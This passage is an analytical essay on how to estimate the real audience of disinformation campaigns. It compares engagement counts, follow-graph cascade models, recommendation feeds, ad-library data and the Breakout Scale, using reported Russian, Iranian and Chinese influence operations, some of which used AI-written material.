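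Clicks can also be concentrated among far fewer people than exposure is. In the Google Search study described earlier, Robertson and colleagues found that 25.1% of participants accounted for 90% of exposure to unreliable news in 2020, but only 7.2% accounted for 90% of the clicks on unreliable news in search results. The gap was much smaller in 2018, at 31.3% and 28.2%, though the researchers tracked clicks differently that year. Counting only clicks would have made exposure to unreliable news look more concentrated than it was, especially in 2020.

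A post's engagement counts also leave out people who see its content elsewhere. Suppose a parent sends a screenshot of the waterworks post to a private chat, where 120 people who hadn't seen the post read it. Its reach rises from 1,500 to 1,620, but the platform's counts don't change. The same happens when someone downloads a video and uploads it again, or describes the claim in a news story. The WhatsApp study could estimate the spread of private messages only because thousands of users had donated their data.

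Each reworded version of a message has its own engagement counts, and so does each identical copy on another platform. The count for any one version or copy misses people who saw only the others, and adding the counts together counts some people more than once because of the overlap described earlier.

When a platform or an operator deletes a post, the post's public counts usually disappear with it. Platforms try to remove the same posts that investigators need to study a campaign, so counts collected months later may cover only the posts that went undetected.

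### Views without viewers

Automated views are an old problem. OODA Loop's *Hackers Manipulated Ratings of Pro-Russian Videos* (2015) describes hackers who raised the view counts of propaganda videos by making other people's computers load them without the owners seeing them.

Platforms try to remove fake views from their counts. YouTube aims to count only "legitimate" views and subtracts those it judges to be fake. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022) followed these corrections on a thousand French YouTube channels for a year and a half. The corrections affected more than half the videos and mostly came relatively late in a video's life. A count taken in a video's first days may therefore include many views that YouTube will later remove.

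The final counts also depended on the fake views. YouTube may miss some of them, or a high count may attract real viewers before YouTube corrects it. In the second case, the final count could be accurate even though the fake views helped raise it.

This problem was more extreme in a campaign before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos with a CNN logo in which celebrities appear to attack Democrats. The videos were in at least eight posts on X by September 11 and 12. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, traced the accounts to a Russian network called Matryoshka.

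On October 16, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of video clips fabricated with AI (quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*, 2026). According to Meduza's summary of the report, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), the clips could gain up to 200,000 views in their first hour, after which the counts stopped moving. They received almost no likes or reposts.

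X counts any logged-in user who comes across a post, so the sudden stop in the count means that hardly anyone was still seeing the clips, although a few extra viewers might not show because X rounds large counts. X could also have stopped recommending the clips after an hour, but that would not explain why so few of the first 200,000 views led to a like. Together, the sudden stop and the low number of likes are strong evidence that most of the views were not from people.

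Engagement counts don't show how many real people watched in the first hour. Suppose a clip has 200,000 views and 10 likes, and all the likes are from real users. People account for about 1,000 of the views if one real view in 100 leads to a like, but about 10,000 if one in 1,000 does. The view count doesn't show which figure is right, and some of the likes could be fake too.

Dismissing every large count from a Russian campaign would also be a mistake. On October 20, a different network, Storm-1516, spread deepfake videos about a Senate candidate in Texas, and Meduza reports that one post had over 1.3 million views. Bloomberg's report came out four days earlier, so its findings can't show whether those views were real.

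Campaign accounts can also inflate engagement by responding to one another. EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* describes a network of 128 TikTok accounts. One account posted 140 comments in a few weeks, 69 of them on videos from two accounts that posted AI-generated content. A comment on those videos could easily have come from the network itself rather than from an outside viewer. In Ichikawa and colleagues' study of coordinated accounts on X, most reactions to the accounts' largest cascades also came from other coordinated accounts.

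### The case for using engagement anyway

An analyst can easily record engagement counts for thousands of posts in a day, even on platforms that would never release a follower graph. The counts also require no assumption about how messages spread, so they avoid the errors that made the independent-cascade model predict cascades ten times too large on Digg.

Engagement counts can also be good for comparing posts of the same type, on the same platform and from the same period. If one campaign video has 50 genuine comments and another has 5,000, the second probably had the larger audience, though the comment counts don't measure how large it was. Engagement can also expose fake views, as the missing likes did in October.

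Some campaigns aim to get people talking, and for these the number of real comments may be more useful than the number of silent viewers. Silva and colleagues cite Ladislav Bittman, a defector who had worked on Soviet-bloc disinformation. Bittman said the KGB judged campaigns partly by how much public discussion they generated abroad, and paid less attention to whether the words had the desired effect.

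### Scoring a campaign by its engagement

Rushing and Xu (2025), in *Quantifying the Engagement Effectiveness of Cyber Cognitive Attacks*, turn these counts into a single score. They wanted to fill a gap in DISARM, a shared catalogue of disinformation tactics, which lists social media engagement as something to monitor but gives no way to measure it. Their formula is

E = I/t, with I = Σ w_j · i_j, summed over every type of interaction j,

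where t is the number of posts the campaign made, i_j is the number of interactions of type j, and w_j is their weight. A view has a weight of 0.1, a like 0.3, a comment 0.7 and a share 1. The score corresponds to a grade, from F for 2 or less to A+, or "viral", for 10,000 or more.

The scoring method was applied to three cases of suspected or official Chinese propaganda. An Instagram post with 37,908 likes and 650 comments scored 11,827, an A+. A YouTube account with 106 videos and 86.6 million views scored about 81,700, also an A+. A Facebook video from the state news agency Xinhua, with 137 reactions, 7 comments and 6 shares, scored 52, a C.

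These scores are not comparable because each uses different counts. The YouTube score includes only views, while the other two leave views out. If the Instagram post had a million views, including them would raise its score from 11,827 to about 111,800.

Rushing and Xu describe engagement metrics as clear indicators of an attack's reach. A few invented cases, some of them built on numbers from earlier examples, show how far the score can be from the audience:

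| Case | Score | Grade | Real people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waterworks post, with its 2,400 views included | 262 | B | 1,500 |
| The same post on a platform that hides views | 22 | C | 1,500 |
| A clip with 200,000 automated views | 20,000 | A+ | 0 |
| A post that only 128 campaign accounts like and comment on, with views hidden | 128 | B | 0 |
| One post that 12,000 people each see once | 1,200 | A | 12,000 |
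| The same message in 40 versions, each seen once by 300 different people | 30 | C | 12,000 |

The last two rows matter most for campaigns that use language models. Dividing by the number of posts makes sense for judging individual posts, but it gives a campaign with many reworded versions a low score even if its total audience is large. The score would also be 30 if all 40 versions had reached the same 300 people.

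Rushing and Xu acknowledge several of these problems. They chose approximate weights without fitting them to data on influence, and they warn that bots or very active users could inflate the score. Their grades allow for about two interactions from the attacker's own accounts, which is far too few for a network like the one in Moldova.

The weights also fit poorly with the definition of an effective attack as one that reaches its target audience "even for a split second". A view is enough under that definition, yet it has the smallest weight. Someone who watches a video and then shares it adds 1.1 to the total, as much as eleven people who only watch. A measure of reach should count each of these twelve people once, though the weights may be reasonable for measuring how strongly people respond.

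Interactions can still give a minimum for a post's reach. If 45 real people liked a post, it reached at least 45 people. This is true of the waterworks post, but it reached more than 30 times that many.

### Following engagement over time

The total can also hide when the engagement happened. Rushing, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness*, therefore divide a campaign into T time windows, such as days or weeks, and compute a score E_τ for each window τ. They then use three measures. The first is persistence:

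P = exp[(1/T) · Σ log(1 + E_τ)] − 1.

Persistence is a geometric mean, so it is low when most windows have little activity. For example, a steady campaign with scores of 20, 18, 16, 15 and 14 and a burst with scores of 83, 0, 0, 0 and 0 both average 16.6, but persistence is 16.5 for the steady campaign and 1.4 for the burst.

The second measure gives recent windows more weight. In place of 1/T, each window gets a weight proportional to exp[−γ(T − τ)], so a larger γ puts more emphasis on the latest activity, while γ = 0 gives persistence again. The third is the re-emergence index:

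R = Σ log(1 + E_τ) over reactivated windows / Σ log(1 + E_τ) over all windows.

A window is reactivated if it is active, it immediately follows at least d inactive windows, and the campaign was active at some earlier point. For example, if a window counts as active when it scores 5 or more, and d is 3, the scores 12, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 14 give an R of 0.353 because the campaign returns in the last window.

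Persistence could help an analyst notice a pattern like the one in October. If the analyst treats a clip as one post in every hour, a clip with 200,000 views in its first hour and none in the next 23 has a persistence of about 0.5. If the same views arrived evenly over the day, its persistence would be 833. But a real fad can also end abruptly, so a low value is a reason to look more closely, not proof that the views are fake.

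Treating the clip as one post in every hour departs from the published formula, which sets E_τ to zero in any window when the campaign posts nothing. Taken literally, the formula leaves out everyone who watches an old video after the campaign has stopped posting, which is a serious flaw for measuring an audience.

Rushing and colleagues tested the measures on 1,850 YouTube videos about 37 topics, 19 of which were debunked claims such as chemtrails and the flat earth. Attention to the debunked claims had no distinctive pattern over time. All 19 re-emerged at least twice, but so did harmless topics such as the Super Bowl halftime show.

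YouTube's data included each video's publication date and its total likes and comments, but not when people had watched or responded. The test therefore shows when popular videos came out. The researchers checked this against daily page views of Wikipedia articles on the same topics. A burst in page views was 10.7 times as likely to start in a week they classed as reactivated as in a random week, but only 20% of all bursts started in reactivated weeks. The YouTube and Wikipedia results also agreed only weakly on how persistent each topic was and how much it re-emerged. To learn when a campaign had an audience, a researcher should record its counts repeatedly while it is running.

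The 2026 paper is more cautious than the first about what engagement means. It notes that likes and comments can reflect approval, criticism, curiosity or coordinated amplification, and it uses the measures to describe online attention. This use is more defensible, and it does not assume that engagement indicates reach.

### Which problems can a network estimate fix?

Estimates based on the sharers' positions avoid some of these errors, but they share others:

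| Problem with platform counts | Does a network-position estimate fix it? |
|---|---|
| Repeat views | Yes, because it counts each follower once |
| Overlapping audiences | Yes, given follower lists |
| Reworded versions | Yes, for the versions the analyst has found |
| Deleted posts | Only if someone recorded the sharers in time |
| Automated views | Yes, unless view counts go into the estimate |
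| Fake sharers | Only if the analyst identifies and removes them |
| Silent viewers | Only through an assumed viewing rate |
| Screenshots and private sharing | No |

Follower lists help most when sharers' followers overlap, as in the five-sharer example. The same calculation works for reworded versions, since the analyst can combine the followers of everyone who shared any version and count each person once.

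A network estimate would also have been very different for the October clips. If an account with 50 followers posts one of the clips and nobody reposts it, at most 50 people can receive it through follow links, however many views X displays. This estimate could miss people who found the clip through search or a recommendation, but it is probably much closer to the true audience than 200,000.

Fake sharers are harder to deal with. If 20 undetected campaign accounts reshare the waterworks post, and each has 1,000 fake followers who follow none of the others, potential exposure rises by 20,000 without adding any readers. Removing all 20 accounts from the list of sharers corrects the count here, but only because none of their followers are real. The fake plumber has real followers who may have seen the post, so the analyst should keep that account on the list and remove only its fake followers.

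To count silent viewers, the estimate still needs a viewing rate, the share of potentially exposed people who saw the post. An analyst can calculate this rate from likes only if they know how often viewers like a post. Using the view count overstates the rate because it treats every repeat view as another person. For the waterworks post, 2,400 views divided by 6,500 potentially exposed people gives 37%, but the true rate was 20%. Automated views could make the error far larger, and the estimate would then lose its main advantage over the displayed figure.

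Neither method measures private sharing. Group chats have no links in the public follower graph, so the estimate for the waterworks post would be the same no matter how many people forwarded a screenshot of it.

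## What changes when a recommendation feed decides who sees a post?

The platform's recommendations showed the waterworks post to 200 people who followed none of its four sharers. They were a small part of the post's audience, but on today's largest platforms recommendations can account for most of the people who see a post. A campaign can also reach people by buying ads. In both cases, people see the message without any chain of follow links leading to them.

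### How a ranked feed picks posts

X published the code for its main feed, For You, in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and updated it in May. In the notes to that update, X (2026) describes a feed that combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learning system finds elsewhere on the platform. One model then ranks them all together.

The search for outside posts doesn't need follow links. helloai explains in *X just open sourced its algorithm* that the system turns every user and post into an embedding, a list of numbers, and looks for the posts that best match the user. It measures the match with a dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

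Suppose each embedding has two entries, the first for local politics and the second for sport. Real embeddings have many more, and their entries rarely have such clear meanings. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and the waterworks post at (0.8, 0.2) have a match of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The same user's match with a football post at (0.1, 0.9) is 0.18. The feed is therefore more likely to select the waterworks post as a candidate, even if this user has no connection to the fake plumber or anyone who follows him.

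The search produces a few thousand candidate posts. For each post, the ranking model predicts how likely the user is to take each of 19 actions and combines the predictions into a score. It then sorts the posts by score.

Ranking also affects what followers see. The reach formula for the five sharers gave every follower the same chance q of seeing a share, but in a ranked feed this chance depends on how the ranking model scores the post for that follower. Two wordings of the same claim, shared by the same accounts, could therefore reach different numbers of followers. Wording may matter more as platforms use language models to analyse posts. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), a language model now analyses every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels, its short-video section, for properties such as topic and tone, and Instagram can use the results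 in ranking.

### How much of what people see comes from accounts they don't follow?

Facebook has the most detailed official figures. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) breaks down views in the US Feed from April to June 2026, leaving out ads:

| Where the post came from | Share of views |
|---|---|
| Friends | 20.2% |
| Groups the user had joined | 14.6% |
| Other accounts the user followed | 14.8% |
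| Recommendations | 36.6% |
| Other, such as Events and logging discrepancies | 13.8% |

A perfect map of friend and follow links would cover only 35% of these views. Adding a membership list for every group would raise this to 49.6%. Recommendations accounted for 36.6%, down from 39.0% in the previous quarter. Meta counts a post that fits more than one category under the first that applies, starting with recommendations, according to its companion guide to the *Widely Viewed Content Report*. The recommendation share may therefore include a few views that a follow link would also explain.

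The share of views that comes from recommendations also varies with the kind of post. Posts with a link to another website received 1.1% of views, and recommendations supplied 0.2 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. For posts without a link, recommendations supplied 37% of views. Meta rounds these figures too coarsely for an exact comparison, but a campaign that posts links to fake news sites may depend less on recommendations than one that posts pictures and videos.

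The best official figures for Instagram and TikTok measure time instead of views. They come from evidence in a competition case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Americans spent most of their Instagram time on Reels, which the court describes as "entirely unconnected", meaning the videos come from accounts the viewer has neither friended nor followed. On TikTok, more than 70% of time went to the For You page, which chooses videos by interest. A viewer may see one video or ten in a minute, so these shares of time can't be read as shares of views.

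X's code contains no equivalent figure. The share of views that go to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow depends on whom people follow and how the trained model scores the available posts, so it can't be calculated from the code alone.

News reports often quote a different number, the share of content that comes from friends. In an appeal brief from August 2026, Meta put this at under 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC’s monopoly case fails* (2026). The rest also includes posts from Pages people follow and groups they have joined, so it is not all recommendations.

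### Why a correction factor doesn't work

If half of a post's views come from recommendations, an estimate based only on follow links can account for at most the other half, however accurate the follow graph is. Doubling the estimate isn't a reliable correction, because the average share of views that come from recommendations across a platform is a poor guide to the share for any one post.

Suppose 100 posts each get 1,000 views from followers, and the platform recommends just one of them, which gets another 100,000 views. Half of all views come from recommendations, so a researcher might estimate each post's total by doubling its follower views. That gives 2,000 views per post, which is twice the true figure for 99 of them and about a fiftieth of the true figure for the recommended post.

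How many viewers an estimate misses also depends on when the analyst makes it. Suppose the feed shows a post to 50,000 people who don't follow anyone sharing it, and one in 500 of them reshares it to their own followers. A forecast based on the campaign's own accounts misses the 50,000 and everyone who sees the post through the 100 new sharers, while an estimate made afterwards from the full list of sharers misses only the 50,000.

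### Paying for an audience

A page with no followers can reach millions of people by advertising, even though its potential exposure in the follow graph is zero. Jones and Dsouza (2026), in *Manufacturing the “Great Replacement”*, document a covert campaign that relied mainly on advertising. From October 2023 to October 2026, anonymous advertisers showed anti-Muslim, anti-migrant and anti-Qatar material to people in 30 countries.

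In a thread about the investigation, Jones (2026) describes the campaign as mixing AI-generated images and songs with real footage of migration and protests. The campaign's audience figures therefore cover both kinds of material and don't measure the audience of AI-written text.

Jones and Dsouza recorded 533 million "exposures". They use the word more loosely than the definition here, for a total that combines several kinds of count:

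| Material | What the source counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,473 Facebook ads | Reach | 94.7 million |
| 359 TikTok ads | Reach | 72.2 million |
| 189 YouTube videos | Views | 132 million |
| 105 videos on one TikTok account | Views | 5.6 million |
| Ads from 17 pages, seen by a commercial tracker | Impressions | 262 million |

These rows add up to 566.5 million, so the published total must exclude some of them, presumably because the tracker and Facebook's records covered some of the same ads.

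The number of people reached is certainly much smaller than these totals. The total for Britain alone is 154 million, more than twice the country's population. Even the rows labelled "reach" add up the overlapping audiences of hundreds of ads. The Facebook ads reached about 64,000 people each on average. If the typical viewer saw ten of them, the 94.7 million would be about 9.5 million people.

However, the records miss some of the advertising. Jones and Dsouza project 831 million exposures after allowing for ads they could not obtain from the archives. They also could not count ads on ordinary websites. In *Revealed*, Jones (2026) describes one that appeared on a revision site for British school students and became known because a user posted a photograph of it on Reddit.

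The investigation also reports where the campaign placed its material separately from the audience it reached. France received 991 of the 2,748 placements, more than any other country, but the largest recorded audiences were in Britain (154 million exposures) and the US (100 million). An analyst who counted only placements would have wrongly concluded that the main audience was in France.

### What ad libraries disclose

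Ad libraries are platforms' public archives of the ads they have run. For a paid campaign, they can be more useful than a follow graph because some give each ad's reach, which platforms rarely publish for ordinary posts. But the analyst has to find the ads first. In July 2024, Jones and Dsouza estimated that this campaign's ads cost up to $270,000, according to Al-Monitor's *Shadow campaign* (2024). Meta, which could see the whole network, later disclosed spending of $1.2 million.

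The figures can also be imprecise. According to an undated methods note by favstats, a site that tracks political advertising, Facebook's library gave only a lower and an upper bound for each ad's impressions, and Google used five broad bands. The site took the midpoint of each Facebook range. If 1,000 ads each have a range of 1,000 to 5,000 impressions, this gives a total of 3 million, but the true total could be anywhere from 1 million to 5 million. Adding more ads doesn't correct the estimate if most of them are near the bottom of their range.

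According to a dashboard by favstats (2026), Meta provides data on whom ads targeted only for the last 7, 30 or 90 days. Someone who discovered a three-year campaign at its end could not use this data to find out whom the first ads had targeted.

### Adding an outside source to the model

A cascade model can represent recommendations and ads with one extra node that has a link to everyone on the platform. If this outside source shows the message to any given person with probability ρ, the chance that person v sees it is

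1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − q)^k(v),

where k(v) is again the number of sharers that v follows and q is the chance of seeing one share. For someone who follows no sharers, this is simply ρ.

Nobody can choose a value for ρ by judgement, because ρ is tiny and applies to a huge number of people. If 100,000 users follow none of the sharers, a ρ of 0.002 adds 200 viewers, as in the waterworks example. If 50 million users follow none of them, the same ρ adds 100,000 viewers, and ρ would have to be 0.000004 to add only 200.

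One way to estimate the outside audience is to count resharers who follow none of the earlier sharers. The waterworks post had 3 reshares from 1,500 viewers, or one in 500. If another post has 40 resharers who follow no earlier sharer, and strangers reshare at that same rate, about 20,000 strangers saw it. If they reshare half as often, the figure is 40,000. This method requires the list of sharers, their follow lists and a resharing rate for strangers, which is the hardest of the three to get. Some of the 40 may also have found the post on a news site or in a private chat, so the estimate covers all outside routes combined.

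Tests of this approach have measured what people did, which is easier to record than what they saw. The MIDSim simulator, which includes recommendations, predicted sharing and commenting well on one event. But very different audiences could produce the same amount of activity, as with the votes on Digg.

### Links that stand for likely recommendations

An outside source with a single ρ treats everyone alike, but a real feed shows posts to people who seem interested. A more realistic model adds a link between two accounts when the platform is likely to recommend one's posts to the other. An analyst could infer these links from public behaviour, for example by connecting people who have reposted or quoted the same accounts.

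Some evidence suggests that extra links help. In the earlier work that Tamura and colleagues cite, interactions such as quotes explained some of the sharing that follow links did not, but this is not direct evidence about views.

Links based on old behaviour may also work less well as recommendations get faster. Meta told investors in July 2026 that more than half of the recommended content in Instagram's Feed was less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. Its largest ranking models can also pick out promising new Reels as soon as someone creates them, before any viewer has responded. To predict those recommendations, an analyst would need something like the platform's own model and its data on each user. X has published code that would help, but not its users' histories.

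### Fitting the model to what people saw

The most direct fix is to record what a sample of people see and fit q and ρ to those records. Suppose 10,000 people, chosen at random from a platform with a million users, let researchers record their feeds. Of these, 400 follow exactly one account that shared a message, and 80 of the 400 see it. The other 9,600 follow no account that shared it, and 48 of them see it. Together, q and ρ give the followers a chance of 80/400, or 0.2, of seeing the message. For everyone else, the chance is ρ alone, which is 48/9,600, or 0.005.

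Scaled to the million users, this gives 8,000 viewers among followers and 4,800 among non-followers, for a reach of 12,800 with a standard error of about 1,100. Using the follow graph alone would have given 8,000, even with the right viewing rate.

But the panel gives the same answer without a network model, since 128 viewers out of 10,000 also scales up to 12,800. The model is useful only if its fitted values also apply to messages that the panel is too small to measure. The waterworks post reached 1,500 people. On a platform with 50 million users, a panel of 10,000 would include 0.3 of the post's viewers on average, so it would most likely record none. An analyst would have to use the values of q and ρ from larger posts, which a ranking model may have treated very differently.

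Robertson and colleagues recorded what people saw in search results, and Pisani and colleagues fitted a model of seeing and retweeting without such records. A convincing test of the two methods together would fit a model to panel data on who saw some posts, then compare its predictions with the recorded audiences of other posts.

Real panels are also not random samples. People who agree to install tracking software or donate their data may use social media differently from those who refuse. Browser extensions also don't record what people see in apps on their phones.

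### Getting data from the platforms

The platforms already hold the records of who saw each post, which a panel tries to recreate. In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers who study systemic risks there, such as threats to elections. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, while Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data. Records of who saw a post are non-public, so Article 40(4) matters most for measuring reach. Because the law concerns risks in the EU, it is less useful for studying a campaign aimed at American voters.

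Platforms have been slow to give access even to public data. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback asked platforms for random samples of posts under Article 40(12). In the first round, only LinkedIn supplied one, and TikTok granted access to its data interface too late to be useful (*SIMODS Report 1*, 2025). By March 2026, according to *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), TikTok and YouTube were giving access through their interfaces, though getting comparable results from them took extra work. LinkedIn was still the only platform to provide a random sample, and no platform shared any non-public data.

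For most platforms, Science Feedback built its own substitute. In the first round, its keyword searches on topics such as migration and the war in Ukraine found about 2.6 million posts with 24 billion views. It then drew 500 posts per platform and country at random, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Fact-checkers found false or misleading claims in about 20% of the view-weighted TikTok sample.

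The same method could estimate a large campaign's share of views. If 5 of the 500 sampled posts belonged to the campaign, it received about 1% of the views on those topics, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A campaign with one view in 10,000 would usually not appear in the sample. The estimate also includes any automated views in the public counts, and it measures impressions rather than reach.

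A much smaller data release would do more for measuring reach. For each post in a campaign, a platform could separately report the number of distinct viewers who saw it through a follow link, a recommendation and an ad, without naming anyone. Meta already publishes Facebook's views by source in its quarterly report, but only for the Feed as a whole. The report's list of individual posts covers just the top 20, nearly all of which had more than 20 million viewers.

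### Where follow links still work best

Follow-graph estimates work best when a post goes to all of the sharer's followers and almost nobody else. The chronological feeds of Digg and early Twitter came close to this, and the social network Mastodon still has one. To estimate the audience on such a feed, an analyst needs the list of sharers, their followers and a viewing rate, which depends mostly on how often people check their feeds.

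Cascade models also fit messaging groups well. Every member of a WhatsApp group receives every message, and no ranking model decides who gets it. A cascade model on a network of groups, like the one for Uttar Pradesh, therefore describes how messages spread on WhatsApp better than it describes a Facebook feed.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Facebook and Instagram users now post publicly far less, and are more likely to scroll through recommended content and send it on in private messages. So a campaign's video may reach its first viewers through a recommendation that no follow graph can predict, and then spread through private chats. A network model would work well for those chats, but outsiders can't see who is connected to whom.

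## How large an audience have AI-written campaigns reached?

Most public information about AI-assisted campaigns comes from the companies whose models the operators used and from firms that track propaganda. Their reports give the number of views, followers and likes, and sometimes describe news stories that a campaign led to. They rarely estimate how many different people saw the material. OpenAI usually rates a campaign's impact on a scale from one to six.

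### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), proposed these ratings so that investigators could compare campaigns as they found them, using only evidence that others could observe and check. The scale has six categories:

| Category | Where the message has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
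| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people who amplify it |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The scale is a rough measure of position in a social graph, though investigators can assign a category without a follower graph. A community in a social graph is a group of accounts with many links to one another and few to anyone else. When a message appears in a second community, it has crossed one of those few links or travelled by some other route, such as a recommendation. The scale records crossings between communities, platforms and media, but not how many people see the message on either side. A post that 50 people see in each of two communities is in Category Two, while one that 500,000 people see in a single community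 is in Category One.

Nimmo calls the Breakout Scale a measure of impact, a word that researchers use loosely. EU DisinfoLab compared the scale with other frameworks and found that some use "effect" or "effectiveness" instead. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains that the scale requires no evidence that anyone changed their behaviour. A campaign can get a high rating because a politician repeated its claim, even if nobody believed it.

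According to CyberScoop, Nimmo is now a principal investigator at OpenAI and wrote its June 2026 report on two campaigns. He invented the scale, which probably makes his ratings more consistent. But part of the evidence is private, so outsiders can't always check the ratings.

### How "Dark Clark" reached Category Five

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian operation in Latin America, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category Five.

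The rating is based largely on one hoax. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives told their superiors that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru. They said they had tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

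The fake message went straight to the schools, so it bypassed the first three categories, which concern social media. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* then reported that one such event had taken place, which corresponds to Category Four. The story reached Europe through a Polish news report, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera. This public response from a politician took the operation to Category Five. A ban would have taken it to Category Six. The school event was arguably already a "concrete action", so the boundary between the top two categories is a matter of judgement.

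None of these steps required an audience figure. The story could have had 5,000 readers or 500,000, and the rating would be the same.

The news reports are public, but the evidence that Russians started the story includes the operatives' own claims. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the operatives also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. If they lied about messaging the schools, the school event and the politician's response would still be real, but the campaign would not have caused them.

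The rating also doesn't measure how far AI-written text travelled, because OpenAI mostly saw the operatives using ChatGPT to write internal reports, and only in a minority of cases to produce campaign material. That material included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

During protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The recording led to an official denial. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, treats such denials as a sign that a story has grown too big for the authorities to ignore. That may be true here, but a government facing protests has good reason to deny the rumour even if only a few hundred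 people have heard it.

### Invented journalists and a false institute

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles on the US-Iran war and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or syndicated under these names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. It rated this part of the campaign Category Four. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category Two.

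The number of articles measures output, and with syndication it may include several copies of the same text. To estimate readers, an analyst would need page views, which the outlets hold. The closest public figure is a follower count. Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but the number of people who read an article can be far lower. With invented rates, if 1% of those followers saw a post sharing an article and 2% of those people opened it, about 20,000 people would see the headline and 400 would open the article.

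Category Four also covers very different kinds of placement. According to NPR, NBC News found that the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. On the American site Daily Kos, one persona posted in the community section, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. An article there is closer to a social media post than to coverage by the outlet.

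In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a fake research institute that called itself the International Burke Institute. Most of its posts got few views and its official accounts had few subscribers, so OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three.

The operation's Telegram channels had larger audiences, generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had generated logos for a dozen channels about Germany, the US, France, Poland and Türkiye. If all twelve were that size and nobody followed more than one, they had 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total. If everyone who followed one channel about a country also followed the others about it, the total would be only 50,000 to 100,000. Analysts can't work out the overlap because Telegram shows outsiders a channel's size but not its subscriber list. Only some of these channels ever posted about the institute, so the potential audience for its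 own material was smaller still.

Meta found that the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic sites, according to Jessica Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Social media counts leave out anyone who read those papers.

### Followers, views and likes

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) gives the most detailed figures. It covers a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to write articles and video scripts, many of them praising Russia's role in Africa. In August 2025 the campaign's main X account had 172 followers, and no post had more than four retweets. A YouTube channel and a TikTok channel with an AI-generated newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. The 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views. The 56 TikTok videos averaged 105 likes, and their views ranged from 87 to 63,300.

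An estimate from follow links could have worked on X. Even if each of the four retweeters had 1,000 followers, potential exposure would be at most 4,172 people. The same method would have failed for the most popular TikTok video, which had 33 times as many views as the channel had followers. Unless those views were fake or came from repeat viewing, most viewers must have been non-followers who found the video through recommendations or some other route.

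OpenAI's first rating of Stop News was probably wrong. In 2024 it put the campaign in Category Three, largely because British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two, although the number of people who had seen the material had not changed.

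Follower counts can also be misleading when an account has been hijacked. One X account in a campaign called "Vague Focus" had 17,000 followers. Its owner created it in 2014 under another name and posted for three days, after which it was silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considers this typical of hijacked and reused accounts. Many of the followers may have signed up for something else or stopped using X, so applying a normal viewing rate to them would probably overestimate the audience.

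Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed nine campaigns for Graphika, a company that tracks online networks. They concluded that AI had helped the campaigns produce more content faster, but that their ability to reach real audiences was still limited, judging by engagement. The review is reasonable evidence that few people responded, but weaker evidence about how many saw the posts.

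One of the nine, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels called Shadow Play, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of its videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. This may be because some views were automated, as with the inflated midterm videos described earlier, but the view counts don't show what share were real. Even if only 5% were, that would be 6 million views.

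Investigators can also disagree about the same campaign. CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to rewrite news articles, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts drew minimal engagement, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that VIGINUM considered its visibility very high.

A campaign can have a higher breakout rating than another but a smaller audience. If Shadow Play stayed on YouTube, it could be rated no higher than Category Two, even if every view was genuine. The Iranian articles are in Category Four, although they may have had only a few thousand readers.

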